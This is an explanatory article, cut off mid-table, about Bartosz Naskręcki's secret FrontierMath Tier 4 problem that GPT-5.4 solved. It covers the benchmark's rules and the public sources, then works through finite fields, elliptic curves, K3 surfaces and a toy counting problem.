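# Bartosz Naskręcki's 13-page mathematics problem and its solution by GPT-5.4

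## What is Naskręcki's problem, and how much of it is public?

In 2025 the Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki wrote a research-level problem for FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics questions that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. The answer is a very large whole number, and Naskręcki's own solution fills 13 pages. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found the number in March 2026, which no AI system had done before. It succeeded in one of eleven attempts.

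Neither Naskręcki nor Epoch AI has published the question, the 13-page solution or the solution that GPT-5.4 produced, so outsiders have only descriptions of them. The fullest is Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* (the "run report"), an anonymised account of the eleven attempts. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system to which GPT-5.4 belongs. The run report places the problem in arithmetic algebraic geometry, which studies shapes defined by polynomial equations through their solutions in whole numbers, fractions or finite number systems. It also gives the general form of the question and the role of each of seven steps in the official solution. The 13 pages refer to the length of the solution, and the question may be only a few lines long.

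### Naskręcki and FrontierMath

Naskręcki works at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań. Wojciech Gajda, a professor there, supervised his May 2014 doctorate on elliptic curves, a family of cubic curves central to modern number theory. The OEIS Wiki's *User:Bartosz Naskrecki* page lists his specialities as arithmetic geometry and mathematical crystallography.

In the summer after he wrote the problem, Naskręcki thought little of AI as a mathematician. Research in Poland (2025) quoted him in July comparing it to "a very advanced calculator". Epoch AI contracted him to try out xAI's Grok 4 and drew on his impressions in *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, so he had some practice in judging a model's mathematics before GPT-5.4 was released. By September 2026 he was publicly asking whether there would still be mathematicians in five, ten or twenty years, according to WP Tech's *Sztuczna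 inteligencja a matematycy. Czy grozi nam ponura przyszłość?* (2026).

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers used to score and compare AI systems. Epoch AI launched it in November 2024, when older mathematics benchmarks could hardly distinguish the leading models any more. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and the best models at first solved fewer than 2% of the questions, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The original questions fall into three tiers, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student.

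Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025. It had 50 problems at launch, two of them public samples and 48 private. Most of the writers were professors or postdoctoral researchers, and each turned some weeks of work into one question that a computer could mark. The best score at launch was about 5%.

An AI system receives the question as text, reasons in writing, and may write and run Python programs as it works. It then submits a final short program, which must produce the answer within 30 seconds. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns none. The system is also asked to explain its reasoning, but the explanation earns no points.

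Each such attempt is called a run. The system starts every run from scratch, with no memory of the others, so eleven runs at a problem are like eleven equally able people working on it separately. The length of a run is measured in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each about as long as a short word. Epoch AI sets a hard limit of a million tokens per run and makes the system submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. Naskręcki estimates that the reasoning in each run at his problem took 100,000 tokens or more, roughly the length of a novel.

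### Why the question is secret

A benchmark of this kind works only while the models have not seen the answers. Models learn from text on the internet, where a published problem would soon appear with its solution. Some tests also let the model search the web. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on an earlier round of tests, defends allowing searches on the grounds that the problems are not public and that looking up mathematical papers is fair.

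After GPT-5.4 solved the problem, Naskręcki wrote on X that he was not free to describe it or discuss how anyone had solved it. He explained that Epoch AI was still using it to test current models and that it would stay in the benchmark with the 47 other undisclosed problems. The commentary site Garry's List reproduces his post in *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI states that the company has access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI has not shared the other 20, the "held-out" problems, with OpenAI. It did not specify in its announcement which group Naskręcki's problem belongs to. Garry's List puts it among the held-out problems but gives no source.

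Much of the reason for secrecy disappeared in September 2026. At the time of GPT-5.4's success, AI systems had solved 20 of the 48 private problems. Six months later a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, solved the last unsolved one, by Jay Pantone of Marquette University, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, as 量子位 reported. Saturated means that some AI system has solved each problem at least once; it doesn't require one model to solve them all in a single run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score as 98%.

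Even so, neither Epoch AI nor Naskręcki appears to have released the question. *AI in math*, Epoch AI's list of its mathematics publications, shows no release of Tier 4 questions up to its latest entry, dated 18 September 2026.

Naskręcki's problem may have been changed or removed from the benchmark since GPT-5.4 solved it. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a second version of the benchmark after a review found many errors. It corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, but did not say which. The official answer to Naskręcki's problem seems unlikely to have been wrong, because GPT-5.4 arrived at the same very large number, which nobody would do by luck. Epoch AI could still have found fault with the wording.

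### Where the public information comes from

Of those who have seen the problem, only Naskręcki and Epoch AI have published anything about it. How reliable a detail is depends mostly on how directly it comes from one of them.

The run report is the best public source on the mathematics. Naskręcki wrote the problem, worked from Epoch AI's reports on the runs, and had Epoch AI's approval for what he published. No other public source sets out the seven steps or follows the runs one by one. The report is rough, though. He produced it with Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, and described it on X as a semi-automatic summary and a very basic overview of the data.

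The scores in the report do not add up. Under Naskręcki's stated rule, a run earns one point for each step it found in full and half a point for each it found in part. His table credits the fourth run with two full steps and four partial ones, which makes 4 points, but lists its total as 3. In all ten failed runs, the listed total is half a point or a full point lower than the sum of the marks. Either the totals are too low or the marks are too high. The factual details in the report, such as which run gave the right answer and what the others submitted, do not depend on this arithmetic and deserve more trust than the scores.

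Epoch AI's announcement is the better source on which system solved what, since Epoch AI ran the tests and keeps the answers. Epoch AI identifies the solver as GPT-5.4 (xhigh), which is GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. It reports ten additional runs, one of which succeeded, while Naskręcki counts eleven runs in all, probably because he includes an earlier run. The announcement contains nothing about the mathematics of the problem.

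Naskręcki's posts on X are first-hand, but he wrote them quickly and in some excitement, and they contain little mathematics. They are useful mainly for his verdict of 5 March, when he called the model's solution "very nice, clean" and almost human. As far as is publicly known, he is the only person who has read the solution and published a judgement of it, and readers have to take his word for its quality.

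His interviews from 2025 are just as direct, but they predate GPT-5.4's success by about half a year, so they cover only how he made the problem and how hard he believed it to be. The figure of 13 pages comes from them, as does his estimate that even a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month to find an approach. Both appear in Science in Poland's *Polish mathematician reveals secrets behind AI test that no human could pass* and in Polskie Radio's *Polish mathematician helps craft ultra-hard exam to test AI's limits* (2025). The two articles don't corroborate each other, because both outlets took their material from PAP, the Polish Press Agency. Naskręcki is the only source for the 13 pages, and outsiders cannot check the count.

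The news stories and commentary of March 2026 are furthest from the facts. Garry's List is useful for the posts it reproduces, and it adds details that would matter if they are right. For example, it says that Naskręcki had proved the underlying result about eight years earlier in a paper he never published, and that he tried the problem on OpenAI's o4-mini-high before submitting it. These details may well come from Naskręcki, since the article quotes him at length, but it does not say where or when he made the remarks. It also credits him with an estimate of 5 to 15 million tokens for the eleven runs together, but the total could not have exceeded 11 million if Epoch AI's usual limit of a million tokens per run applied.

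### Three common misreadings

Naskręcki had a full solution before any AI system attempted the final version of his problem, so GPT-5.4 did not settle an open problem, which is one that nobody has solved. Every problem in FrontierMath's first four tiers needs a known answer, because a computer checks responses against it. Epoch AI keeps a separate collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, for problems that professional mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them when Epoch AI tried it on that collection in March 2026.

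Naskręcki's exam question dates from 2025. Epoch AI held a symposium that year to finalise Tier 4 and asked each participant to bring a problem on a technique from their own research, and Naskręcki submitted his in May. The knowledge behind it took much longer to build up, and Polskie Radio put that at 15 years of research. The Indian broadcaster NDTV exaggerated when it reported that the problem "took nearly 20 years to design". The number comes from Naskręcki's post of 5 March, in which he wrote of a task "one has curated for about 20 years". Twenty years before that post, he was still eight years short of his doctorate, though the word "curated" does suggest that he had had some of the ideas in mind for a long time.

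GPT-5.4 (xhigh) solved Naskręcki's problem. Many readers have confused it with GPT-5.4 Pro, a different system that Epoch AI covered in the same short announcement. Each solved a Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model, but the problems were different. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved its problem with the help of a 2011 preprint (a paper posted online ahead of journal publication), which let it skip much of the intended work and which the problem's author had not known about. Neither Naskręcki nor Epoch AI has reported that GPT-5.4 (xhigh) found the key to his problem in an old paper.

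## Which branches of mathematics does it draw on?

In the run report, Naskręcki names the field as arithmetic algebraic geometry, where two older fields overlap. The shapes come from one of them, algebraic geometry. The other is number theory, which studies whole numbers and the number systems built from them. His biography in AISPL's *Mathematical discovery in the age of AI* (2026), the notice for one of his talks, lists algebraic geometry and number theory as his specialities.

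According to Garry's List, Naskręcki drew on "Galois theory, algebraic geometry, and arithmetic". Arithmetic here means number theory, so the only addition is Galois theory, the study of symmetries among the solutions of an equation. The site gives no source for including it, but the claim is easy to believe because Galois symmetries appear almost everywhere in arithmetic geometry.

Some sources give longer lists of branches, but these describe the wider benchmark rather than this problem. Science in Poland says Tier 4 as a whole includes number theory, topology, combinatorics, mathematical analysis and algebraic geometry, and Epoch AI says the entire benchmark covers "most major branches of modern mathematics". One kind of analysis does appear in the run report, where five of the eleven runs tried to express a count with tools from analytic number theory, which studies whole numbers using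 sums and estimates. The model chose this approach, and Naskręcki does not list it among the steps of his own solution.

In the X post that introduced the run report, Naskręcki wrote that his next post would cover the field of mathematics that interests him most and the qualities such questions require. Searches for that post turn up nothing. If it exists, it may be more about his interests than about this problem.

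Finite fields, the small number systems in which arithmetic geometers do much of their counting, are the most likely setting, though the run report does not mention them. All eleven runs began by working out small cases by brute force and comparing two ways of counting solutions, which is usually possible over finite fields.

### Counting the points on a curve

A polynomial equation combines variables raised to powers, as in y = x². Quanta Magazine's *String Theory Inspires a Brilliant, Baffling New Math Proof* (2025) ranks such equations among the simplest and most common in mathematics. The solutions of an equation in two variables form a curve, such as the circle given by x² + y² = 1, and those of an equation in three variables form a surface.

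A geometer may study the curve's shape, while a number theorist asks which of its points have whole numbers or fractions as coordinates. The unit circle has infinitely many such points, including (3/5, 4/5), and a simple formula produces them all. Most equations have no such formula, and even deciding whether a solution exists can be very hard. Mathematicians therefore often start by studying the same equation in a number system small enough to check every case.

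Arithmetic modulo 5 uses only the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. After each calculation, one divides by 5 and keeps the remainder, so 3 + 4 is 2, and 3 × 4 is also 2. One can also divide in this system. Since 2 × 3 leaves remainder 1, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 3. A finite field is a finite system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide like this. Remainders modulo any prime number p form a finite field, but remainders modulo 6 do not, because 2 × 3 is 0 there and one cannot divide by 2. Other finite fields have sizes that are higher powers of primes, such as 25. The size of a finite field is usually written q.

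The best-studied curves in this subject are elliptic curves. Over most finite fields, one can write such a curve as y² = x³ + ax + b, where the cubic on the right has no repeated root. Mathematicians also include one extra point "at infinity", which they treat as lying on every vertical line, so that any two points of the curve can be added. To add two points, one draws the line through them, finds the third place where it meets the curve, and reflects that point in the horizontal axis. The algebra behind this construction also works in a finite field.

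The squares modulo 5 are 0, 1 and 4, so a value of x gives a point on the curve y² = x³ + x modulo 5 only if x³ + x is one of these.

| x | x³ + x | Remainder modulo 5 | Possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 68 | 3 | none |

That makes three points, and the point at infinity brings the count to four.

How many should one have expected? Apart from 0, half the numbers modulo an odd prime p are squares, and each of those has two square roots. A typical value of x therefore has an even chance of giving two points and an even chance of giving none, or one point on average. There are p values of x, and the point at infinity makes p + 1. The trace of the curve is the amount by which the true count falls short of this:

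trace = p + 1 − count

Here the trace is 6 − 4 = 2. A negative trace means the curve has more points than expected. In the 1930s the German mathematician Helmut Hasse proved that the trace is at most 2√p in absolute value, so every elliptic curve modulo 5 has between 2 and 10 points.

### Families of curves and their ranks

Replacing a fixed number in the equation with a parameter turns one curve into a family. In y² = x³ + tx, each value of the parameter t gives a separate curve. Modulo 5, the values t = 1, 2, 3 and 4 give curves with 4, 2, 10 and 8 points, whose traces are 2, 4, −4 and −2. These counts include both the smallest and largest that Hasse's theorem allows, 2 and 10. The value t = 0 gives y² = x³, which has a sharp point at the origin and is not an elliptic curve. Most families have a few such exceptions, and computing a total over the whole family, as Naskręcki's question requires,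 means treating them separately.

Much of Naskręcki's early research was about families of elliptic curves over the rational numbers. An elliptic curve can have infinitely many points with coordinates that are fractions, but a finite set of them always generates the rest through a rule for adding points. The rank measures how large that set must be. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many of these points. On a curve of rank 1, a single point generates all the others, apart from adding points from a finite set, and a curve of rank 2 needs two independent points.

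His doctoral thesis is titled *Ranks in families of elliptic curves and modular forms*, according to Gajda's list of former students. He also wrote about families of elliptic curves built from Pythagorean triples, the whole-number sides of right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5. Two more papers followed in 2016, one on how ranks are distributed across families and one on families whose parameters come from quadratic expressions in two variables.

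Ranks are closely connected to point counts. *AI Mathematician* (He, 2026) describes the computer experiments of the 1960s in which Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer plotted the two against each other. Curves with many independent fractional points tended to have more points than expected modulo primes, and this pattern led to one of the best-known conjectures in mathematics. In a family, one can look for the same effect by averaging traces. Naskręcki and Matija Kazalicki later studied sums of the squared traces.

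### What Galois theory adds

Galois theory studies symmetries among the solutions of an equation. For example, the equation x² = 2 has two solutions, √2 and −√2. If a true statement about them otherwise uses only fractions and ordinary arithmetic, swapping the two throughout leaves it true. Their sum is 0 and their product is −2 in either order.

It applies to finite fields too. Modulo 5 the number 2 has no square root, but one can add a new number √2, just as one adds the square root of −1 to the ordinary numbers. This gives a field of 25 elements a + b√2, where a and b run from 0 to 4. One symmetry of this field raises every element to the fifth power. It leaves the numbers 0 to 4 unchanged (for example, 2⁵ is 32, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5), but it sends √2 to (√2)⁵ = 4√2, which is the same as −√2 modulo 5. This symmetry is called Frobenius, after the German mathematician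 Georg Frobenius. In a field built up from arithmetic modulo p, Frobenius raises every element to the power p.

Frobenius determines point counts because it leaves an element unchanged exactly when that element belongs to the original field. On the curve y² = x³ + x, x = 1 gives no point modulo 5, because 2 has no square root there. In the field of 25 elements it gives two points, (1, √2) and (1, −√2), and Frobenius swaps them. The same happens at x = 4. Counting the points modulo 5 therefore means counting the points that Frobenius leaves unchanged.

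The word "trace" comes from matrices. The trace of a matrix, which is a grid of numbers, is the sum of the entries on its main diagonal. Mathematicians can attach to an elliptic curve a two-dimensional space on which Frobenius acts as a two-by-two matrix, and the trace of that matrix equals p + 1 minus the point count. The trace is also the sum of two complex numbers whose product is p. For the curve above, the sum is 2 and the product is 5, so the numbers are 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i, where i is the square root of −1.

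For the field of 25 elements, one squares both numbers before adding them. The squares are −3 + 4i and −3 − 4i, with sum −6, so the count is 25 + 1 + 6 = 32. For the field with 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 elements, one uses tenth powers instead. Their sum is 474, so the curve has exactly 9,765,152 points. Checking five values of x was enough to get an exact seven-digit count, which is one way a problem in this area of mathematics can have a very large answer without needing a very large search.

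### Slicing a surface into elliptic curves

Point counts on surfaces are harder. Naskręcki (2017), in *On a Certain Hypergeometric Motive of Weight 2 and Rank 3*, handled one family of surfaces by cutting each surface into elliptic curves. The equation of the family is

xyz(1 − (x + y + z)) = 1/(256t)

and each value of the parameter t gives a surface. His argument covers a general finite field of odd size q, with conditions on t that exclude a few awkward cases. Arithmetic modulo 7 with t = 2 is small enough to follow by hand. Since 256 × 2 = 512 leaves remainder 1 on division by 7, the right-hand side is simply 1. The point x = 1, y = 1, z = 2 lies on the surface, because 1 × 1 × 2 × (1 − 4) is −6, which is the same as 1 modulo 7. A brute-force count would test all 343 combinations of x, y and z.

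Naskręcki cuts the surface with the planes x + y = s(x − y), which all contain the z-axis, like pages meeting at the spine of a book. Modulo 7, s can be any whole number from 0 to 6, and an eighth plane, x = y, counts as s = ∞. Neither x nor y can be zero on the surface, because that would make the left-hand side of the equation zero. Every point therefore has a definite ratio of x to y, which places it in exactly one slice.

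Inside a slice, x and y are no longer independent, so the surface equation becomes the equation of a curve. For most values of s, a change of coordinates turns this curve into an elliptic curve:

Y² = X³ + ¼(s² − 1)²X² + s²(s² − 1)³X/(64t)

The letter s is now the parameter of a family of elliptic curves. The points of the slice match those of the elliptic curve, except that two or four points of the elliptic curve have no partner in the slice. Naskręcki shows that when s is an ordinary number, four points have no partner if −(s² − 1)/t is a square in the field, and otherwise two have none. In the example, the elliptic curve at s = 2 has 6 points, four of which have no partner, so the slice has 2.

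A few slices are not elliptic curves. At s = 1 and s = −1, the plane would force y or x to be zero, so the slice is empty. At s = 0, and at the two square roots of t/(t − 1) if the field contains them, the slice is a singular curve, which means it crosses itself or has a sharp point. Naskręcki counts the points on these curves by writing the coordinates in terms of a single variable and accounting for the few values where this description fails.

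Then he adds up the slices. In the example they come out as follows.

| s | Plane modulo 7 | Kind of slice | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = −y | singular curve | 4 |
| 1 | y = 0 | empty | 0 |
| 2 | x = 3y | elliptic curve, 4 points missing | 2 |
| 3 | x = 2y | singular curve | 7 |
| 4 | x = 4y | singular curve | 7 |
| 5 | x = 5y | elliptic curve, 4 points missing | 2 |
| 6 | x = 0 | empty | 0 |
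| ∞ | x = y | elliptic curve, 2 points missing | 6 |

The surface has 28 points.

The slicing does more than organise the count once Naskręcki completes the surface by adding points at infinity and smoothing out its singularities. He proves that the completed surface always has 22q − 2 more points than the original. For q = 7 that is 152 more, which brings the total to 180.

The completed surface is a K3 surface, a type that plays roughly the role among surfaces that elliptic curves play among curves. For a typical value of t, the number of points on it is

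1 + q² + 19q + trace

where the trace again comes from Frobenius, now acting on a three-dimensional space. The term 19q comes from 19 independent curves on the surface, among them the pieces that replace its special slices. In the example, 1 + 49 + 133 is 183, so the trace must be −3.

Naskręcki then shows that a single elliptic curve is enough to find this last number. Suppose that the field contains a number S whose square is (t − 1)/t. If a is the trace of the curve

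y² = x³ − 2x² + ½(1 − S)x

then the trace for the surface is a² − q. With t = 2 modulo 7, the fraction (t − 1)/t is 4, so S can be 2. The curve becomes y² = x³ − 2x² + 3x, which has 10 points, and its trace is 8 − 10 = −2. The formula gives (−2)² − 7 = −3, as it should. Working backwards, the completed surface has 180 points and the original has 28. Seven values of x on one curve have replaced 343 combinations on the surface.

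In the paper's title, "rank 3" means that the trace is a sum of three complex numbers. For the trace −3, these are 7, −5 + 2√6 i and −5 − 2√6 i. "Weight 2" means that each has absolute value q; the two numbers belonging to an elliptic curve have absolute value √q and weight 1. A motive is, loosely, the part of a shape's geometry that is responsible for such numbers. "Hypergeometric" refers to another formula for the same trace, which does not use slices. This formula is the finite-field version of the hypergeometric series, a classical type of infinite sum. By computing one trace in two ways, Naskręcki obtained an identity between two hypergeometric sums that look quite different.

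Galois theory enters through S. The equation of the surface contains only t, so the count cannot depend on the choice of square root of (t − 1)/t. Choosing −2 instead of 2 in the example gives a different elliptic curve, with 6 points and trace 2. Its trace has the opposite sign but the same square, so the answer for the surface is still −3.

Over the fractions, S is often irrational, and the same ambiguity becomes an obstacle. Naskręcki uses a map whose formula contains S to link the original surface to another built from a pair of elliptic curves. Replacing S by −S gives a second map. In general, neither map can be written with fractions alone, but the Galois symmetry exchanges them, so their sum stays the same and needs no square root, just as (1 + √2) + (1 − √2) = 2. He proves that this combined correspondence still carries over the part of the geometry that produces the trace.

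Naskręcki has continued to work on K3 surfaces since then. He and other mathematicians have studied one that arises in calculations about particle collisions, and he and Kazalicki have connected others with Diophantine triples, sets of three numbers in which the product of any two is one less than a square (1, 3 and 8, for example). No public information links the secret problem to any of these papers, and if Garry's List is right, the result behind it comes from work that he never published.

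## What does the problem ask, and how does the official solution proceed?

The problem is to find "the exact value of a summation over a family of algebraic objects", in the words of Naskręcki's run report, and the answer is a large integer. He has disclosed nothing else about the question directly. Given the field, the objects are most likely curves or surfaces, but the phrase could cover other things. Summing over a family means computing one number for each member and adding the results.

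His remarks on the solution and the model's mistakes give a few more details about the problem. One step of the solution determines what satisfies "the problem's constraints", so parts of the family presumably do not count. In every run the model tested small values of a parameter by brute force, but it could not run its code at the value in the question. That value, perhaps the size of a finite field, therefore seems to be too large for direct computation. In two runs the model answered zero. According to Naskręcki, one component of the answer does vanish, and the model took this to mean that no parameters met the constraints. So the answer has at least one other component, and some parameters do meet the constraints.

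These clues suggest that the solver is asked, roughly, to take a family that depends on some large number, keep the members that meet certain conditions, count something for each, and add up the counts. The counting is the least certain part, because Naskręcki mentions "the count" when describing one step but does not say what he counts.

### A public problem with the same kind of answer

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* contains five sample questions with full solutions, one from each fifth of the difficulty range. The easiest of them is a question in algebraic geometry over a finite field. It asks how many nonzero points the curve

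x³y + y³z + z³x = 0

has over the field with 5¹⁸ elements, "up to scaling", which means that multiplying x, y and z by the same nonzero number does not give a new point. The field has 3,814,697,265,625 elements, so nobody can test every combination.

A short program can count the points over the fields with 5, 25 and 125 elements. It finds 6, 26 and 126 points, one more than the size of the field each time. This pattern fails for the field with 5¹⁸ elements, where the count differs from 5¹⁸ + 1 by more than 11 million.

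The right answer requires the genus of the curve, a whole number that measures its complexity. A circle has genus 0, an elliptic curve has genus 1, and this curve has genus 3. Six complex numbers determine the point counts of a genus 3 curve, compared with two for an elliptic curve. Over the field with 5ⁿ elements, the count is 5ⁿ + 1 minus the sum of the nth powers of these six numbers. The numbers come in three pairs, so the three small counts are enough to find them. They are the six solutions of z⁶ = −125.

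For n from 1 to 5, the nth powers of these numbers add up to zero, and the simple pattern holds. At n = 6 each power is −125, the six powers add up to −750, and the curve has 15,625 + 1 + 750 = 16,376 points. At n = 18 each power is (−125)³ = −1,953,125, the sum is −11,718,750, and the curve has 3,814,708,984,376 points.

In the same example, one can naturally count either points up to scaling or all the triples (x, y, z) that solve the equation. Modulo 5, each point corresponds to four triples, and (0, 0, 0) belongs to no point, so 6 points give 6 × 4 + 1 = 25 triples. Every run at Naskręcki's problem compared "two natural ways of counting solutions". He does not specify them, but they may be something of this sort.

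### From the objects to a special class (S1 to S3)

Naskręcki labels the seven steps of the official solution S1 to S7 and describes each in a single line, so any account of the mathematics behind them is interpretation. His 2017 paper on the surfaces xyz(1 − (x + y + z)) = 1/(256t) illustrates how such steps fit together, because its argument goes through stages that resemble the first six. The paper may have nothing else in common with the secret problem.

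S1, "Structural decomposition", is to "Identify a relevant lower-dimensional structure." Naskręcki cut his surfaces into elliptic curves, replacing a two-dimensional problem with many one-dimensional ones, and S1 may be a similar step.

It could also be a splitting into factors. Naskręcki lists, among the strategies the model tried, recognising that the object "decomposes into a product of simpler components". He considers this strategy, together with a classification of auxiliary objects, the closest to the official solution. A cylinder is a product in this sense, since every horizontal slice is the same circle and a circle and a height describe the whole. A cone is not a product, because its circular slices shrink towards the tip. Either slices or factors would give S2 something simple enough to compute with.

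S2, "Invariant computation", is to "determine a key numerical invariant of the objects." An invariant is a number that stays the same when one rewrites an object in different coordinates. The genus is an invariant of a curve, and in Epoch AI's sample it determined how many unknown numbers the solver had to find.

The Euler number is an invariant of a surface that generalizes the formula for polyhedra, corners minus edges plus faces. It is easy to compute for a surface sliced into elliptic curves, because ordinary slices contribute nothing and each special slice contributes a fixed amount that depends on its type. On the completed 2017 surfaces, the slices at s = 1 and s = −1 contribute 9 each, the slice at s = 0 contributes 4, and the two at the square roots of t/(t − 1) contribute 1 each, for a total of 24.

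S3, "Deep geometric structure", is described as "Recognise that the objects belong to a special class." The 2017 paper does this partly by using the number 24. For a surface sliced into elliptic curves in this way, an Euler number of 24 means that it is a K3 surface, whereas 12 would have meant a simpler type. If the official solution is similar, S3 uses the invariant from S2 to identify the class.

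Naskręcki needed theorems about a narrower class of K3 surfaces, those with a *Shioda–Inose structure*, named after the Japanese mathematicians Tetsuji Shioda and Hiroshi Inose. Such a surface is related to a pair of elliptic curves through a *Kummer surface*. To build the Kummer surface, mathematicians take all pairs (P, Q), with P on one curve and Q on the other, and treat (P, Q) as the same as (−P, −Q), where the minus sign means reflection in the horizontal axis. They then smooth out the few singular points of the result. The K3 surface has a two-to-one map onto this Kummer surface, and the map preserves the part of the geometry that produces the trace. Naskręcki proved that his surfaces have a Shioda–Inose structure by slicing them in a second way, which put their equation into a form already known to come from two elliptic curves.

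Another of Epoch AI's samples shows how much a solver can gain by recognising a class. The solver must count the sets of four 1000 × 1000 matrices that meet certain conditions. Each matrix must be its own inverse, some pairs must commute (AB = BA), and the other pairs must obey a rule equivalent to ABA = BAB. Two sets count as the same if a change of coordinates turns one into the other.

The solver has to notice that the four swaps of neighbours in a row of five items obey the same rules as the matrices. Each set of matrices therefore represents the rearrangements of five items. Every such representation splits into building blocks of seven kinds, with sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The solver then never has to handle a large matrix, and only needs to count the ways to choose blocks whose sizes add up to 1,000. Order doesn't matter, but two kinds of the same size count as different. The answer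 is 625,243,878,951.

### Auxiliary objects and a counting formula (S4 and S5)

The instruction for S4, "Associated objects," is "Derive explicit auxiliary objects." In the matrix problem, these objects are the seven building blocks. The word "explicit" matters because a theorem in arithmetic geometry may guarantee that a related curve exists without giving its equation, which is needed to count the curve's points.

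The 2017 paper shows what deriving one can involve. Naskręcki starts from two unknown elliptic curves, y² = x³ + ax + b and y² = x³ + cx + d, and writes down the surface that they would produce. Comparing its coefficients with those of his own surface gives four equations linking a, b, c, d and t. The solutions fall into three families. He discards two of them, because they turn one of the curves into y² = x³, which is not elliptic. After some simplification the third family gives y² = x³ − 2x² + ½(1 − S)x, the curve that determines the trace of the surface, and a partner,

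y² = x³ + 4x² + 2(1 + S)x

where S² is (t − 1)/t as before. There is a two-to-one map from one curve to the other that respects the addition of points, and elliptic curves related in this way have equally many points over any finite field that contains S. With t = 2 modulo 7 and S = 2, for example, both have 10. That is why Naskręcki needed only one of them to find the trace of the surface.

S5 is "Counting formula": "Express the count in terms of data of the auxiliary objects." For the 2017 surfaces, the data are a single number, the trace a of either elliptic curve. Combining the paper's results shows that the original surface has

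q² − 4q + 3 + a²

points over a field of q elements that contains S. For t = 2 modulo 7, where a is −2, this gives 49 − 28 + 3 + 4 = 28, the same number that the slices give. A smaller case is easy to check by hand. With t = 3 modulo 5, the elliptic curve has 8 points and trace −2, so the formula gives 25 − 20 + 3 + 4 = 12. The equation of the surface then asks for four nonzero numbers x, y, z and w that add up to 1 and multiply to 2 modulo 5. The only possibility is 1, 2, 4 and 4 in some order, and there are 12 orders.

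The data in the secret problem could equally be a trace or something else, such as the number of points of a certain kind on a curve. Either way, once S5 gives the formula, the solver can forget the original objects and work with the simpler auxiliary ones.

### Constraints and cancellation (S6 and S7)

S6, "Constraint classification", reads "Determine which subsets satisfy the problem's constraints." The word "subsets" is unclear, but it may mean that objects qualify in groups, so that one can accept or reject a whole type at once. Naskręcki lists a strategy that supports this reading: "Classify auxiliary objects by discrete invariants to determine the feasible set." A discrete invariant takes separate values, like a whole number or a yes-or-no property, so it sorts objects into distinct types. The feasible set is everything that meets the constraints.

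Naskręcki carried out a classification like this in 2017. A typical surface in his family contains 19 independent curves, but some contain 20, and he wanted to find every rational value of t for which this happens. The number is 20 exactly when the auxiliary curves have *complex multiplication*, an unusual kind of extra symmetry. Each elliptic curve has a number, the j-invariant, that identifies it up to a change of coordinates. Naskręcki had a formula for the j-invariants of his curves in terms of t. When t is rational, they are either rational or irrational solutions of quadratic equations with rational coefficients. Mathematicians had already listed the j-invariants of these two kinds that come with complex multiplication, 13 of the first and 58 of the second, so he had 71 numbers to check instead of infinitely many fractions. They led to 15 values of t, including 1, 9, 81 and −4.

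S7 is "Global cancellation": "Use symmetry to simplify the final calculation." In his conclusions, Naskręcki calls it a "cancellation at scale" argument that simplifies the entire computation. The most natural interpretation is that a symmetry of the family pairs members whose contributions have opposite signs, so that a large part of the sum cancels without being computed. This would require the formula from S5 to determine which contributions have opposite signs, and the classification from S6 to determine whether each qualifying member's partner also qualifies, since otherwise their contributions would not cancel.

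### A toy problem

The following problem, invented for illustration, is far easier than Naskręcki's. Let p ≥ 5 be a prime number. Consider all the curves y² = x³ + ax + b modulo p whose cubic has three distinct roots modulo p. Count the points on each curve, including the point at infinity, and add up the counts. What is the total when p = 101?

For p = 5, only two cubics qualify: x³ + x, with roots 0, 2 and 3, and x³ + 4x, with roots 0, 1 and 4. The curves have 4 and 8 points, so the total is 12.

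The condition on the roots is the constraint, and the first job is to find out how many curves satisfy it. Trying every pair (a, b) would work for small p, but it is quicker to start from the roots. A cubic with roots r, s and u is (x − r)(x − s)(x − u), and it lacks an x² term exactly when the roots add up to zero. So one chooses r and s, and u has to be −r − s. If r is 0, any of the p − 1 nonzero values will do for s. If r is one of the p − 1 nonzero numbers, s must avoid r, −2r and −r/2, because each of these would make two roots equal. That leaves p − 3 choices. Altogether there are

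(p − 1) + (p − 1)(p − 3) = (p − 1)(p − 2)

ways to choose the roots in order. Each cubic appears six times, once for each order of its roots, so the number of curves is (p − 1)(p − 2)/6. This gives 2 curves for p = 5 and 5 for p = 7.

| Curve modulo 7 | Roots of the cubic | Points | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| y² = x³ + 6x | 0, 1, 6 | 8 | 0 |
| y² = x³ + 3x | 0, 2, 5 | 8 | 0 |
| y² = x³ + 5x | 0, 3, 4 | 8 | 0 |
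| y² = x³ + 6 | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| y² = x³ + 1 | 3, 5, 6 | 12 | −4 |

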